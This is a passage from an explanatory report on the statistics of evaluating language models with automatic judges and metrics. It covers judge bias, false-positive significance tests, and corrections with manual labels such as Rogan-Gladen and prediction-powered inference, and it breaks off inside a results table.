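Family preference may not be the whole explanation. Petrov and colleagues noted that o3-mini and o1-pro presented their solutions clearly, while some competing models mixed several attempts together, and a clear but wrong proof may be easier to believe. The expert grades are also weaker evidence for five models added late, including the top four, because the graders knew more about which model wrote those solutions.

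Judges have improved since then but still fall short of experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote errors into correct solutions to the same six problems, producing 48 proofs with known faults. They measured agreement with a statistic that equals 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. All fourteen judges stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Without those aids the best reached only 0.53, because the judge then had to solve the problem itself.

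Judges now differ in how generously they grade. On a scale of 0 to 7, Kimi K2.5 marked about 2.2 points too high and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 0.6 too low. A new method, in which the judge argues for each possible grade before choosing one, cut Gemini's error to 0.3 points too high and raised its agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. Newer models may do better. Because people planted the errors in the proofs, we can't tell from the study whether a judge is more lenient with one model's proofs than another's. Proofs written in a formal language such as Lean avoid this problem because software checks every step.

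### Error rates for each pair of models

An evaluator has to measure a judge's errors separately for each comparison to learn whether they depend on the models being compared. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using between 414 and 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, all including Claude Opus 4. They had two judges choose between the same answers. Here sensitivity is the share of votes for Claude where the judge also chose Claude, and specificity is the share of votes for its rival where the judge also chose the rival.

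| Claude Opus 4 against | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Neither judge was consistently better. In the Qwen comparison, people preferred Claude in 45.1% of votes, but the error rates in the table imply that GPT-4o-mini would prefer Claude in about 62% and GPT-5.2 in about 56%, so both judges would pick the wrong winner.

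Chen and colleagues calculated ordinary 90% confidence intervals from the judges' verdicts alone for each of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-5.2 judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, the intervals contained the true win rate nearly every time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals for the same comparison never did, and neither judge's intervals ever contained the true rate for Qwen. Intervals corrected with human votes on a tenth of the data contained the true rate about 90% of the time, as intended, but were 27 to 30 points wide.

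Each error rate comes from about 20 to 25 votes, so its standard error is around 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2's error rates on Gemini 2.5 Pro imply a judged win rate of about 59%, which is inconsistent with intervals that nearly always contained the true 49.6%. Each Chatbot Arena vote also reflects one user's taste, so some of the judges' "errors" are disagreements that two people might have had.

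Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, developed a test of automatic metrics that needs no human labels. They damage an output slightly, for example by dropping a word, and check whether a metric scores the original higher. A metric's local accuracy is how often it scores the original higher within one context, such as the outputs of a single system. In machine translation, every metric's accuracy differed significantly from system to system, and the ranking of the metrics changed too. In speech recognition, accuracy varied between speakers. For English-to-German translation, the metrics did worst on poor translations and improved as quality rose, so they would make more errors when grading a weak system than a strong one.

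The test covers automatic metrics in general, not just judge models. It also can't directly detect bias towards one system, because it compares each output only with a damaged copy of itself. A metric could pass equally often on two systems' outputs and still score one system too high.

### What equal agreement would have to show

Judges match people well on some tasks, as the large judge did in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study of answer extraction. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of the 54 models it tested agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, or better. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, found that such agreement depends heavily on the task. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that comparing judges with a single pooled human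 label can make them look better than they are. When it evaluated judges and people in the same way, people did better on all three of its benchmarks.

A judge can agree with manual review at the same high rate for both models and still make the comparison unfair, if its errors mostly raise one model's score and lower the other's. Judges differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, the ChatGPT judge flagged too many acceptable answers, while the Grok and Gemini judges more often missed violations.

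Before assuming equal errors, an evaluator has to show that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each match across the two models, using answers to the benchmark's own questions and reviewers who don't know which model wrote them. Any difference also has to be small compared with the gap in scores. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 right answers from each model and the judge accepts 95 of each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about −6 to +6 points. If both models are right on 70% of questions, a six-point difference would create a false gap of about four points, so a check of that size could support a ten-point lead but not a three-point one.

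## Why does a significance test on automatic scores not settle the comparison?

A significance test on automatic scores checks whether the apparent gap between the models differs from zero. As the 300-item example showed, it can detect a gap that comes entirely from scoring errors. A short calculation shows how often that would happen.

### False positives when the models are equal

Suppose two models have the same true accuracy, but scoring errors give model A a 3-point lead. A modest difference in error rates is enough to cause this. If both models answer 70% of items correctly, the scorer produces that lead by rejecting 5% of A's correct answers and about 9% of B's. Fiedler measured a larger difference in error rates for mathematics.

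For each item, subtract B's mark from A's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. Let these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, meaning that the two models' marks differ on about a quarter of the items (in the 300-item example, they differed on 80). The standard error of the gap is then 0.5/√n, and the test statistic is centred on

0.03 / (0.5/√n) = 0.06√n

instead of on zero. The gap counts as significant if the statistic falls outside ±1.96, which happens with probability

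Φ(0.06√n − 1.96) + Φ(−0.06√n − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Items | Centre of the test statistic | Chance of a "significant" gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 9% |
| 500 | 1.34 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1.90 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 2.68 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 4.24 | 99% |

With error-free scoring, the last column would be 5% in every row. A stricter cut-off doesn't help much, because at 5,000 items the false gap would still reach p < 0.001 about 83% of the time.

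A significance test detects a gap caused by scoring errors as often as a real gap of the same size. Miller calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time, under assumptions that imply less variation between questions than in this comparison. On such a benchmark, a 3-point gap that comes entirely from the scorer would also be significant 80% of the time.

The test can also favour the worse model. If B is truly 1 point better and scoring errors shift the gap 3 points toward A, A appears 2 points better. With 5,000 items and the same standard deviation, A would score significantly higher about 81% of the time.

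### High agreement with people

Researchers who use a judge model often first measure its agreement with people on a small sample and, if agreement is high, run their significance tests on the judge's scores for the full set. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice in simulations. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations.

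Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two raters. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. By a widely used convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" agreement and higher values are "almost perfect". For rating scales, researchers use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Arawjo generated human scores for groups with no true difference between them, then produced judge scores with faults that earlier studies had found in real judges. Some simulated judges were noisy, some favoured one group, some rewarded length and some avoided the ends of the scale. Arawjo ran ordinary significance tests on the judge scores and counted how often they gave false positives.

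On a five-point rating scale, the false-positive rate was highest when weighted kappa was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily as the correlation between judge and human scores rose. On right-or-wrong marks, a higher kappa reduced the rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. When the judge's errors favoured neither group, the rate stayed near 5% at every level of agreement, so the inflation came from errors that favoured one group.

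These rates depend on how much bias Arawjo built into the judges, so other judges with a kappa of 0.81 may not have a rate of 37%. Across all the simulated comparisons on rating scales and continuous scores, tests on uncorrected judge scores gave false positives about 15% to 17% of the time. With real judges the rates were between 57% and 97%, but that experiment gave each group a different judge, which is a harsher test than the usual practice of using one judge for both models.

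### Why agreement statistics miss the problem

A judge that agrees more with people could be riskier, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, and reviewers' scores for their outputs have a standard deviation of 1. The judge adds 0.15 to every score for A and subtracts 0.15 from every score for B, which gives A a false lead of 0.3. The judge's scores may also contain random noise. The table shows the chance that an unpaired test on 200 outputs from each model finds a significant gap.

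| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Correlation with reviewers | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 56% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 85% |

The false lead is the same in every row. A less noisy judge agrees more with reviewers, but it also narrows the error bars, so the test is more likely to find the false lead significant. The judge's bias barely affects the correlation because outputs differ from one another by far more than the judge's shift of 0.15.

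Weighted kappa counts a constant shift in scores as disagreement, so a judge can't exceed 0.99 unless its bias is tiny. This is why the risk on rating scales falls again at the highest kappa values.

For right-or-wrong marks, kappa reflects how often the judge errs, but not which model the errors help. If half of all answers are right, a kappa of 0.81 means that the judge and the reviewers agree on 90.5% of all answers. If the judge's errors on the other 9.5% raise and lower both models' scores equally, they create no gap. If they all raise model A's score or lower model B's, they create a false gap of 19 points. A higher kappa allows fewer errors, but even at 0.95 the false gap could be 5 points.

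Correlations across many systems have a similar weakness. At the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition, organisers long rated automatic metrics by how well their scores correlated with human scores over all the competing systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 results. For English-to-German translation, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97 over 22 systems, but 0.81 without two outliers. The correlation for another metric, YiSi-2, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Almost any metric can tell a very bad system from the rest, which alone can produce a high correlation. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a metric can compare two systems of similar quality, which is the comparison researchers usually want to make. Mathur and colleagues concluded that metrics are an inadequate substitute for human evaluation.

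### The essay demonstration

Arawjo's main demonstration uses 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay on a five-point scale. Their average scores for the four topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15 and did not differ significantly (p = 0.47).

Arawjo then imagined a researcher who has human scores for only 30 randomly chosen essays per topic and relies on judge models for the rest. The researcher takes sensible precautions, such as averaging the scores of six judges from six providers and giving the judges example essays from outside the study. On the sample, the judges' weighted kappa with the human scores is 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement. The researcher therefore runs the test on the judges' scores for all 860 essays and gets p = 0.00019. Three of the six pairs of topics also differ significantly.

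The judges had created these differences. They scored one topic 0.15 points higher than the human raters did and another 0.06 points lower. When Arawjo used prediction-powered inference to correct the judges' scores with the 120 human scores, the p-value rose to 0.31.

Arawjo also redrew the sample of 120 essays 300 times. The median kappa was 0.63, so the researcher would usually have felt reassured. The corrected test found a significant difference in 15 of the 300 draws, or 5%. The uncorrected test doesn't use the human scores, so it gave the same false finding every time.

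Arawjo chose these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the demonstration shows that a false finding can occur despite ordinary precautions, but not how often this happens. The judges were also mostly small or older models. The demonstration compared essay topics rather than language models, but the statistical problem is the same.

Scoring errors can also hide a real gap. In a second example, with synthetic data, a new prompt improves an AI system's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. On 60 items, the judge's scores differ by −0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98, which suggests no effect. The judge's agreement with human scores is 0.83 (1 is perfect). Correcting the estimate with human scores for 15 items under each prompt gives a difference of 1.43 points,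 with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. In repeated draws of the data, this correction changes the conclusion only about 63% of the time, so 15 items would often be too few.

### Topic models

The same problem affected topic modeling, an older field. A topic model finds themes in a large collection of documents and represents each theme as a list of words. People consider a topic good if its words clearly belong together. To save time, developers adopted an automatic score called NPMI, which is high when a topic's words often occur near each other in a reference collection of text. Earlier studies had found that NPMI matched people's judgments of the topic models of the time.

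Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers on newer topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed that the newer models produced more coherent topics than earlier ones, but none had asked people to judge the topics. The researchers then compared one classical model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic, either by rating how related its words were or by trying to spot a word that didn't belong.

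A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and the classical model came second. The crowdworkers were better at spotting the odd word in D-VAE's topics, but they rated the classical model's topics higher.

To estimate how often the automatic scores would be misleading, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150, treated them as the output of two models, and ran significance tests on both the automatic and the human scores. Depending on the metric and the reference text, between 19% and 48% of the significant differences in automatic scores came without a meaningful difference in human scores. These percentages are false discovery rates, the share of significant results that are false, so they aren't comparable with the false-positive rates above.

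Part of the cause was that the error differed between models. D-VAE tended to produce narrow topics with rare words, such as "waterline", "turrets" and "boilers", and rare words that occur together score highly on NPMI. Crowdworkers said they knew the words about 70% of the time for D-VAE's topics and over 90% for the other models'. They may have underrated topics they didn't understand, so some of the error may be in the human scores. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

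### Choosing between two translation systems

Translation researchers have the largest body of evidence on how often automatic scores identify the better of two systems. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 translation systems, collected by Microsoft, to calculate the percentage of system pairs that each metric ordered as people did. The table shows the results. COMET is a neural metric trained on human ratings, and BLEU is the older word-matching score.

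| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,344 | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| People found a significant difference (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 96.5 | 88.2 |
| People's p-value was between 0.001 and 0.05 | 541 | 90.6 | 74.3 |
| Parliamentary discussions, significant difference | 78 | 93.6 | 61.5 |

The figures for all pairs partly reflect noise in human judgments, because people found no significant difference in almost half of them, so the other rows are more informative. BLEU got the order wrong in about a quarter of the pairs where people found a modest but significant difference, and it did little better than chance on transcripts of parliamentary discussions.

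A significance test on the metric's own scores removes many of the wrong calls that come from having too few sentences, but others remain. In *MT Evaluation*, a lecture on these results, Kocmi (2022) reports that the test raised agreement with people from 83.4% to 95.1% for COMET and from 74.6% to 83.4% for BLEU. Even when BLEU's difference was significant, people disagreed with the BLEU ranking in one case out of six. The test also wrongly rejected 17.3% of systems when it used COMET scores and 27.4% when it used BLEU scores.

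The lecture also reports that BLEU agreed with people on 99.4% of 161 pairs in which one system was an improved version of the other, but on only 90.7% of 246 pairs that compared Microsoft's system with an unrelated one. COMET agreed with people on about 98% of both groups. We would expect this pattern if BLEU's errors were similar for related systems but different for unrelated ones. The 99.4% probably overstates BLEU's reliability, though, because Microsoft had usually used BLEU to choose which improved versions to keep. A version that people would have liked but BLEU scored lower would rarely have reached the human raters.

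Some researchers deal with unreliable metrics by ignoring small score gaps. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) tested six metrics that compare a model's code with a reference solution. On a set of short Python snippets, no metric could identify with 95% certainty the model that developers preferred when scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100. On a second dataset, a 2-point gap was enough. The minimum gap therefore depends on the dataset, as well as on the models tested. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, a 5-point minimum would not have prevented the mistake about InstructGPT, which trailed the leading system by 19 points on exact match although it was at least roughly as good.

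### Steady scores and noisy people

The best defence of automatic scores is that manual review can also pick the wrong system. Wei and Jia (2021) argue in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that metrics can sometimes identify the better system more often than people can.

A system's true quality can be defined as the average score it would get from an unlimited number of human ratings. The average of a small sample of ratings is unbiased, or right on average, but it can be far off in any one evaluation because ratings vary so much. A metric's average is biased, but it hardly changes from one set of test sentences to another. Choosing the better system requires only the correct sign of the gap between the two, so a metric with a small bias can choose correctly more often than a small sample of human ratings.

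At WMT, human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of about 29. If one system is truly 1 point better than another, it would get the higher average human rating only about 60% of the time with 100 ratings per system, and about 72% of the time with 600. If a metric's bias moves the gap by half a point in the wrong direction, the better system will still score higher nearly every time, given enough sentences. If the bias moves the gap by 1.5 points, the worse system will score higher nearly every time.

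Wei and Jia compared automatic metrics with human results on 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT's 2016–2019 competitions. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation's meaning with a reference, ranked 10.2% of pairs differently from the human results, and BLEU ranked 14.1% differently. After adjusting for noise in the human results, they estimated that BERTScore was as accurate as an evaluation with about 600 human ratings per system. Even an annotator who always gave the same sentence the same score would need to rate at least 10,000 sentences to detect a 1-point difference reliably. In 2019, the top five Chinese-to-English systems were less than 3 points apart.

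Human evaluators also seem to have been wrong in one case. At the 2020 competition, the first human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better, and a second human evaluation favoured the metrics.

The argument works when human ratings are few, noisy but unbiased, and the metric's bias is small compared with the true gap. Wei and Jia acknowledge that crowdworkers and professional linguists rate translations differently, so human ratings may be biased too. The argument also depends on the task. The best metrics got about 30% of 136 pairs of summarisation systems wrong, and no metric came close to expert reviewers, however few expert ratings the researchers used.

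Wei and Jia's analysis shows why a larger test set can't make a metric reliable. Bias accounted for 8.6 of BERTScore's 10.2 points of error and 12.7 of BLEU's 14.1. Even with unlimited test sentences, BERTScore would put about one pair of systems in twelve in the wrong order, and each of those errors would be statistically significant. They also count it as an advantage that BERTScore found a significant difference in more than half of the pairs where people did not. But any metric with low variance would do that, whether or not its bias favored the better system.

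Metrics work well for comparing systems of similar quality only if the metric's bias shrinks along with the true gap. That is plausible for two versions of one system, which tend to make similar mistakes and use similar wording. For two unrelated models, the bias can stay large while the true gap approaches zero, and the difference in scores then mostly reflects the bias.

Kamalloo and colleagues' results show that a significance test on automatic scores can favour the wrong system when the metric misjudges one system more than the other. Zero-shot InstructGPT scored 12.6 points higher than the search system DPR under manual review, but 33 points lower under exact match. Exact match would favour DPR on almost any set of questions, whereas someone who read just 20 answers from each system would put InstructGPT ahead about 80% of the time.

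An evaluator can't tell from the automatic scores whether a comparison is more like BERTScore at WMT or exact match on InstructGPT, because in both cases the scores are steady and the p-values are low. Wei and Jia suggest that people could skip human evaluation if they could reliably estimate a metric's bias. But estimating that bias for a comparison between two particular models takes manual labels on outputs from both.

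## How can a sample of manual labels correct the comparison?

Suppose people label a random sample of two models' outputs as right or wrong. These outputs have both an automatic score and a manual label, so they form a calibration sample. The simplest way to use it is to compare the models on the manual labels alone. That comparison is valid but imprecise, because people can label only a small part of a benchmark. Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to use the thousands of automatic scores as well.

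The Rogan-Gladen method uses the labels to estimate the scorer's error rates, then uses those rates to estimate true accuracy from the automatic score. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead uses the labels to directly estimate the error in the gap between the two models' automatic scores.

### Solving the score formula for true accuracy

The score formula is s = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)g, where t is the model's true accuracy, f the undercount rate and g the overcount rate. Collecting the terms in t gives s − g = t(1 − f − g), so

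t = (s − g) / (1 − f − g).

The denominator is Youden's J. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Lee and colleagues recommend the same correction for judge models.

In the calibration sample, the undercount rate f is the share of answers labelled right that the scorer rejected, and the overcount rate g is the share of answers labelled wrong that it accepted. If f is 10%, g is 20% and the model's score is 62%, the corrected accuracy is (0.62 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 60%.

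Dividing by J magnifies every error in these estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − t)²g(1 − g)/m₀ + t²f(1 − f)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of automatically scored outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of outputs that people labelled wrong and right. Take a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.6. A model scores 72% on 1,000 outputs, and people label 200 others, 140 of them right and 60 wrong. The corrected accuracy is 70%, with a 95% interval that extends about 9 points either side. The 200 labels alone would give an interval of about 6 points either side, so in this case the judge makes the estimate worse.

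Even with unlimited automatic scores, the correction beats the labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. For a model with a true accuracy of 50% and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both rates must exceed about 85%, which means a J above 0.71. The requirement is stricter for models further from 50%. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and found that none met the requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

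The correction fixes the bias. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, ordinary confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### One calibration sample for every model

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration sample as in the outputs under test. If that holds for every model, people can label one model's answers once and use the resulting estimates to correct the scores of all later models, which could save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues argue that the assumption is plausible because evaluators use the same judge and prompt throughout. The models' accuracies can differ, because sensitivity is measured only on right answers and specificity only on wrong ones.

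With shared error rates, subtracting B's corrected accuracy from A's makes g drop out:

t_A − t_B = (s_A − s_B) / J.

When the error rates really are equal, this undoes the shrinkage they cause.

But as long as J is positive, the corrected gap always has the same sign as the apparent one. It is also about as statistically significant, because dividing by J stretches the gap and its error bars together. If the scorer's bias towards A created the gap, the correction makes that false gap larger. An evaluator therefore can't use shared calibration to check whether the scorer's error rates differ between the two models.

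Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal error rates for both models may fail if an answer's length or style affects the judge. They suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, for example, which would help if the evaluator knew which features mattered. The remaining option is to label both models' answers and correct each score with that model's own error rates. This avoids the assumption, but the evaluator then divides by two estimates of J, each from its own small sample.

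### Choosing a replacement model at Verint

Verint, which makes customer service software, used a Bayesian form of shared calibration when replacing a model that its supplier was withdrawing. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's question-answering system, which handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku. Verint wanted a replacement that answered at least as well.

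Three assessors together graded 146 answers drawn at random from the outputs of all the models under consideration. Casey and colleagues dropped 25 answers from the SQuAD benchmark because too few of them were wrong to estimate the overcount rate. They then compared several automatic scorers with the assessors' grades and kept the one that agreed best, a judge that reads the answer alongside the source documents. On the company's own test questions, the judge accepted 37 of 40 right answers and 5 of 14 wrong ones.

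Five out of 14 is a very uncertain estimate of an overcount rate, so Casey and colleagues instead calculated a distribution of plausible rates, with a mean of 37.5% and a 90% interval from 19% to 58%. They drew thousands of pairs of error rates from such distributions, calculated the gap between two models for each pair, and used the spread of those gaps as the interval. On the company's test questions, Qwen3-32B was 9.8 points ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement.

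The size of this gap is not reliable, because the method starts by assuming that every answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, although the assessors had marked 40 of 54 answers right. This assumption pulls every estimate towards 50%. The judge accepted 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers, and the method estimates the model's true accuracy at 60.8%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula with the same error rates gives about 84%. The method also shrinks gaps, to about a third of the Rogan-Gladen size on these questions. An evaluator who uses the method should replace the 50% starting point with an estimate from the labels.

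The method also can't reverse the order of two models, because it assumes the scorer has the same error rates for both. Casey and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable because their scorer has access to reference answers, which makes it less likely to repeat a model's mistakes. They couldn't test it because they had only 14 wrong answers, spread over about ten models.

### Prediction-powered inference

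In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a method that makes no assumptions about how a scorer errs. They designed it for scientific research, where a machine-learning system might predict the shapes of millions of proteins while laboratories can measure only a few. In a benchmark, the scorer takes the place of the prediction system and manual review takes the place of the laboratory.

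To estimate one model's accuracy, the evaluator averages the automatic scores on the unlabelled outputs. The evaluator then calculates the scorer's average error on the labelled outputs (the automatic score minus the manual label) and subtracts it from that average. If the evaluator chose the labelled outputs at random, the scorer's average error on them should be about the same as on the rest. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation under the name "difference estimator".

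Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply PPI to comparisons between two systems. For each item, let d be model A's automatic score minus model B's, and let h be the same difference in manual labels. With right-or-wrong marks, d and h are each 1, 0 or −1. The estimated gap is

(mean of d on the unlabelled items) + (mean of h − d on the labelled items).

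On average, d is the same in both groups of items, so the two d terms cancel and leave the mean of h, which is the true gap. Because reviewers labelled both models' answers to the same items, the correction includes any scorer bias toward A or B. It can therefore eliminate or reverse the apparent gap.

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_d / N + σ²_(h−d) / n),

where N is the number of unlabelled items, n is the number of labelled ones, and each σ² is the variance of the quantity in its subscript. With thousands of unlabelled items, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled ones.

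Gao and colleagues tested this approach on six sets of human ratings from the Conference on Machine Translation. The results were generally more precise when both systems translated the same sentences than when each translated different ones. They also provide a permutation test for small samples, where the normal distribution that gives the 1.96 is a poor approximation.

### An example with 200 labelled items

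Suppose a judge scores models A and B on 2,000 items, and A leads by 14 points. If d, the per-item difference between the two scores, has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 1.1 points and the ordinary 95% interval runs from 11.8 to 16.2. Reviewers then label both models' answers to another 200 randomly chosen items, 400 answers in all.

The manual labels leave the comparison unchanged on 136 of the 200 items. On 45 items they shift it one step towards B, because the judge wrongly accepted A's answer or wrongly rejected B's. On 19 items they shift it one step towards A. The correction is (19 − 45) / 200 = −13 points, so A's estimated true lead is 14 − 13 = 1 point.

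The standard deviation of h − d on these items is 0.55. The standard error of the estimate is

√(0.5²/2,000 + 0.55²/200) = 0.040,

or 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +9. The judge's 14-point lead was almost entirely a scoring error, and the data can't show which model is better. The interval does exclude a true gap of 14 points, by a wide margin.

### How much weight to give the automatic scores

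In this example, PPI gives a slightly wider interval than the labels alone. If h also has a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval is ±7.9 points with PPI and ±6.9 points with only the 200 labelled items. The judge makes so many mistakes on individual items that correcting them adds more noise than the extra 2,000 items remove.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the automatic scores an adjustable weight, w. The estimated gap becomes

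(mean of h on the labelled items) + w × (mean of d on the unlabelled items − mean of d on the labelled items).

Setting w to 1 gives the original PPI estimate, and setting it to 0 uses the labels alone. The term that w multiplies is the difference between the judge's gaps on two random groups of items, so it is zero on average. Any weight the evaluator fixes in advance therefore gives an unbiased estimate. The weight that gives the narrowest interval is cov(h, d) / [(1 + n/N) var(d)].

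The table shows the effect in the example.

| Weight on the automatic scores | 95% interval, points either side |
|---|---|
| 0 (labels alone) | 6.9 |
| 0.36 (best weight) | 6.4 |
| 1 (original PPI) | 7.9 |

If the judge's gap on the 200 labelled items was also 14 points, the estimate is +1 for any weight. In practice, evaluators calculate the best weight from the same labelled items, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

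The improvement from 6.9 to 6.4 is modest. Gao and colleagues show that, when there are many more unlabelled items than labelled ones, the automatic scores reduce the variance by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation between h and d. Here the correlation is 0.4, so the reduction is at most 16%. A judge that marks 84% of individual answers correctly can produce these figures, so a fairly accurate judge can still add little to a comparison. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, because a scorer that tends to favour the wrong model on individual items would get a negative weight and would still reduce the variance.

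Before PPI++, *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) combined a small number of human judgements with automatic scores in essentially the same way. It also found a small gain. Using 10,000 human judgements of summaries and of answers to questions, it found that the automatic scores cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

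Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method using the same information would do better in the worst case, so the limit on savings comes from the data rather than the method. To halve the labelling, the automatic scores must correlate with human judgement at about 0.71, assuming that annotators agree perfectly. For most of the questions in their study, the variation between annotators judging the same output was about as large as the variation between outputs. With that much disagreement, even a perfect metric could only halve the number of labels needed. Modern automatic judges correlate with human judgement better than the metrics of 2018 did, but disagreement between reviewers still limits the savings.

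Chen and colleagues proved that PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen when both use labels from the model under test. For right-or-wrong marks, PPI with the best weight reaches the lowest variance that any such method can achieve in large samples. If the model is right half the time, the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity, and automatic scores are unlimited, Rogan-Gladen improves on the labels alone only when J is above 0.71. Under the same conditions, the original PPI needs a J above 0.5, and weighted PPI improves on the labels with any judge that does better than chance.

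### What the labels must be like

PPI makes few assumptions about the scorer but relies heavily on the labelled sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the core requirements, including that the labelled and unlabelled data are comparable and that the prediction model is independent of the data used for the analysis. For a benchmark, people should therefore label a random sample of items rather than, say, those that look suspicious, and nobody should have tuned the judge on that sample. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 labelled items, the judge will look more accurate on those items than it is on the other 2,000, and the correction will be too small.

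PPI also can't reuse another model's labels, whereas Rogan-Gladen can. Suppose people have labelled the answers of an older model with a true accuracy of 75%. The judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones also scores that model at 75%, because its two kinds of error happen to cancel, so the measured correction is zero. A new model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%, and PPI with the old labels would leave that score unchanged. Rogan-Gladen would correct it to (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%, provided that the judge has the same error rates on both models.

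Both methods treat the manual labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when reviewers make mistakes, the estimated error rates measure how often the judge disagrees with the reviewers, not how often it is wrong. An evaluator can correct for this if the reviewers' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If the reviewers and the judge both tend to accept fluent but wrong answers, their mistakes are related, and the corrected comparison will still favour the more fluent model.

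### Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5

Fiedler tested both methods on the MMLU-Pro comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using the answer key in place of manual labels. For each subject, Fiedler drew a third of the questions at random as the calibration sample and tested the methods on the judges' marks for the rest.

For shared calibration, Fiedler labelled only Qwen's answers and used the resulting error rates for both models. This represents the situation of a company that has labels for its current model but none for a challenger. For PPI++, Fiedler used the same number of labels to cover both models' answers to half as many questions. Fiedler also tried versions of each method with both models' answers labelled for every calibration question, which takes twice as many labels. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

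| Method | Biology, judge Mistral Large | Biology, judge Gemma 4 | Mathematics, judge Mistral Large | Mathematics, judge Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
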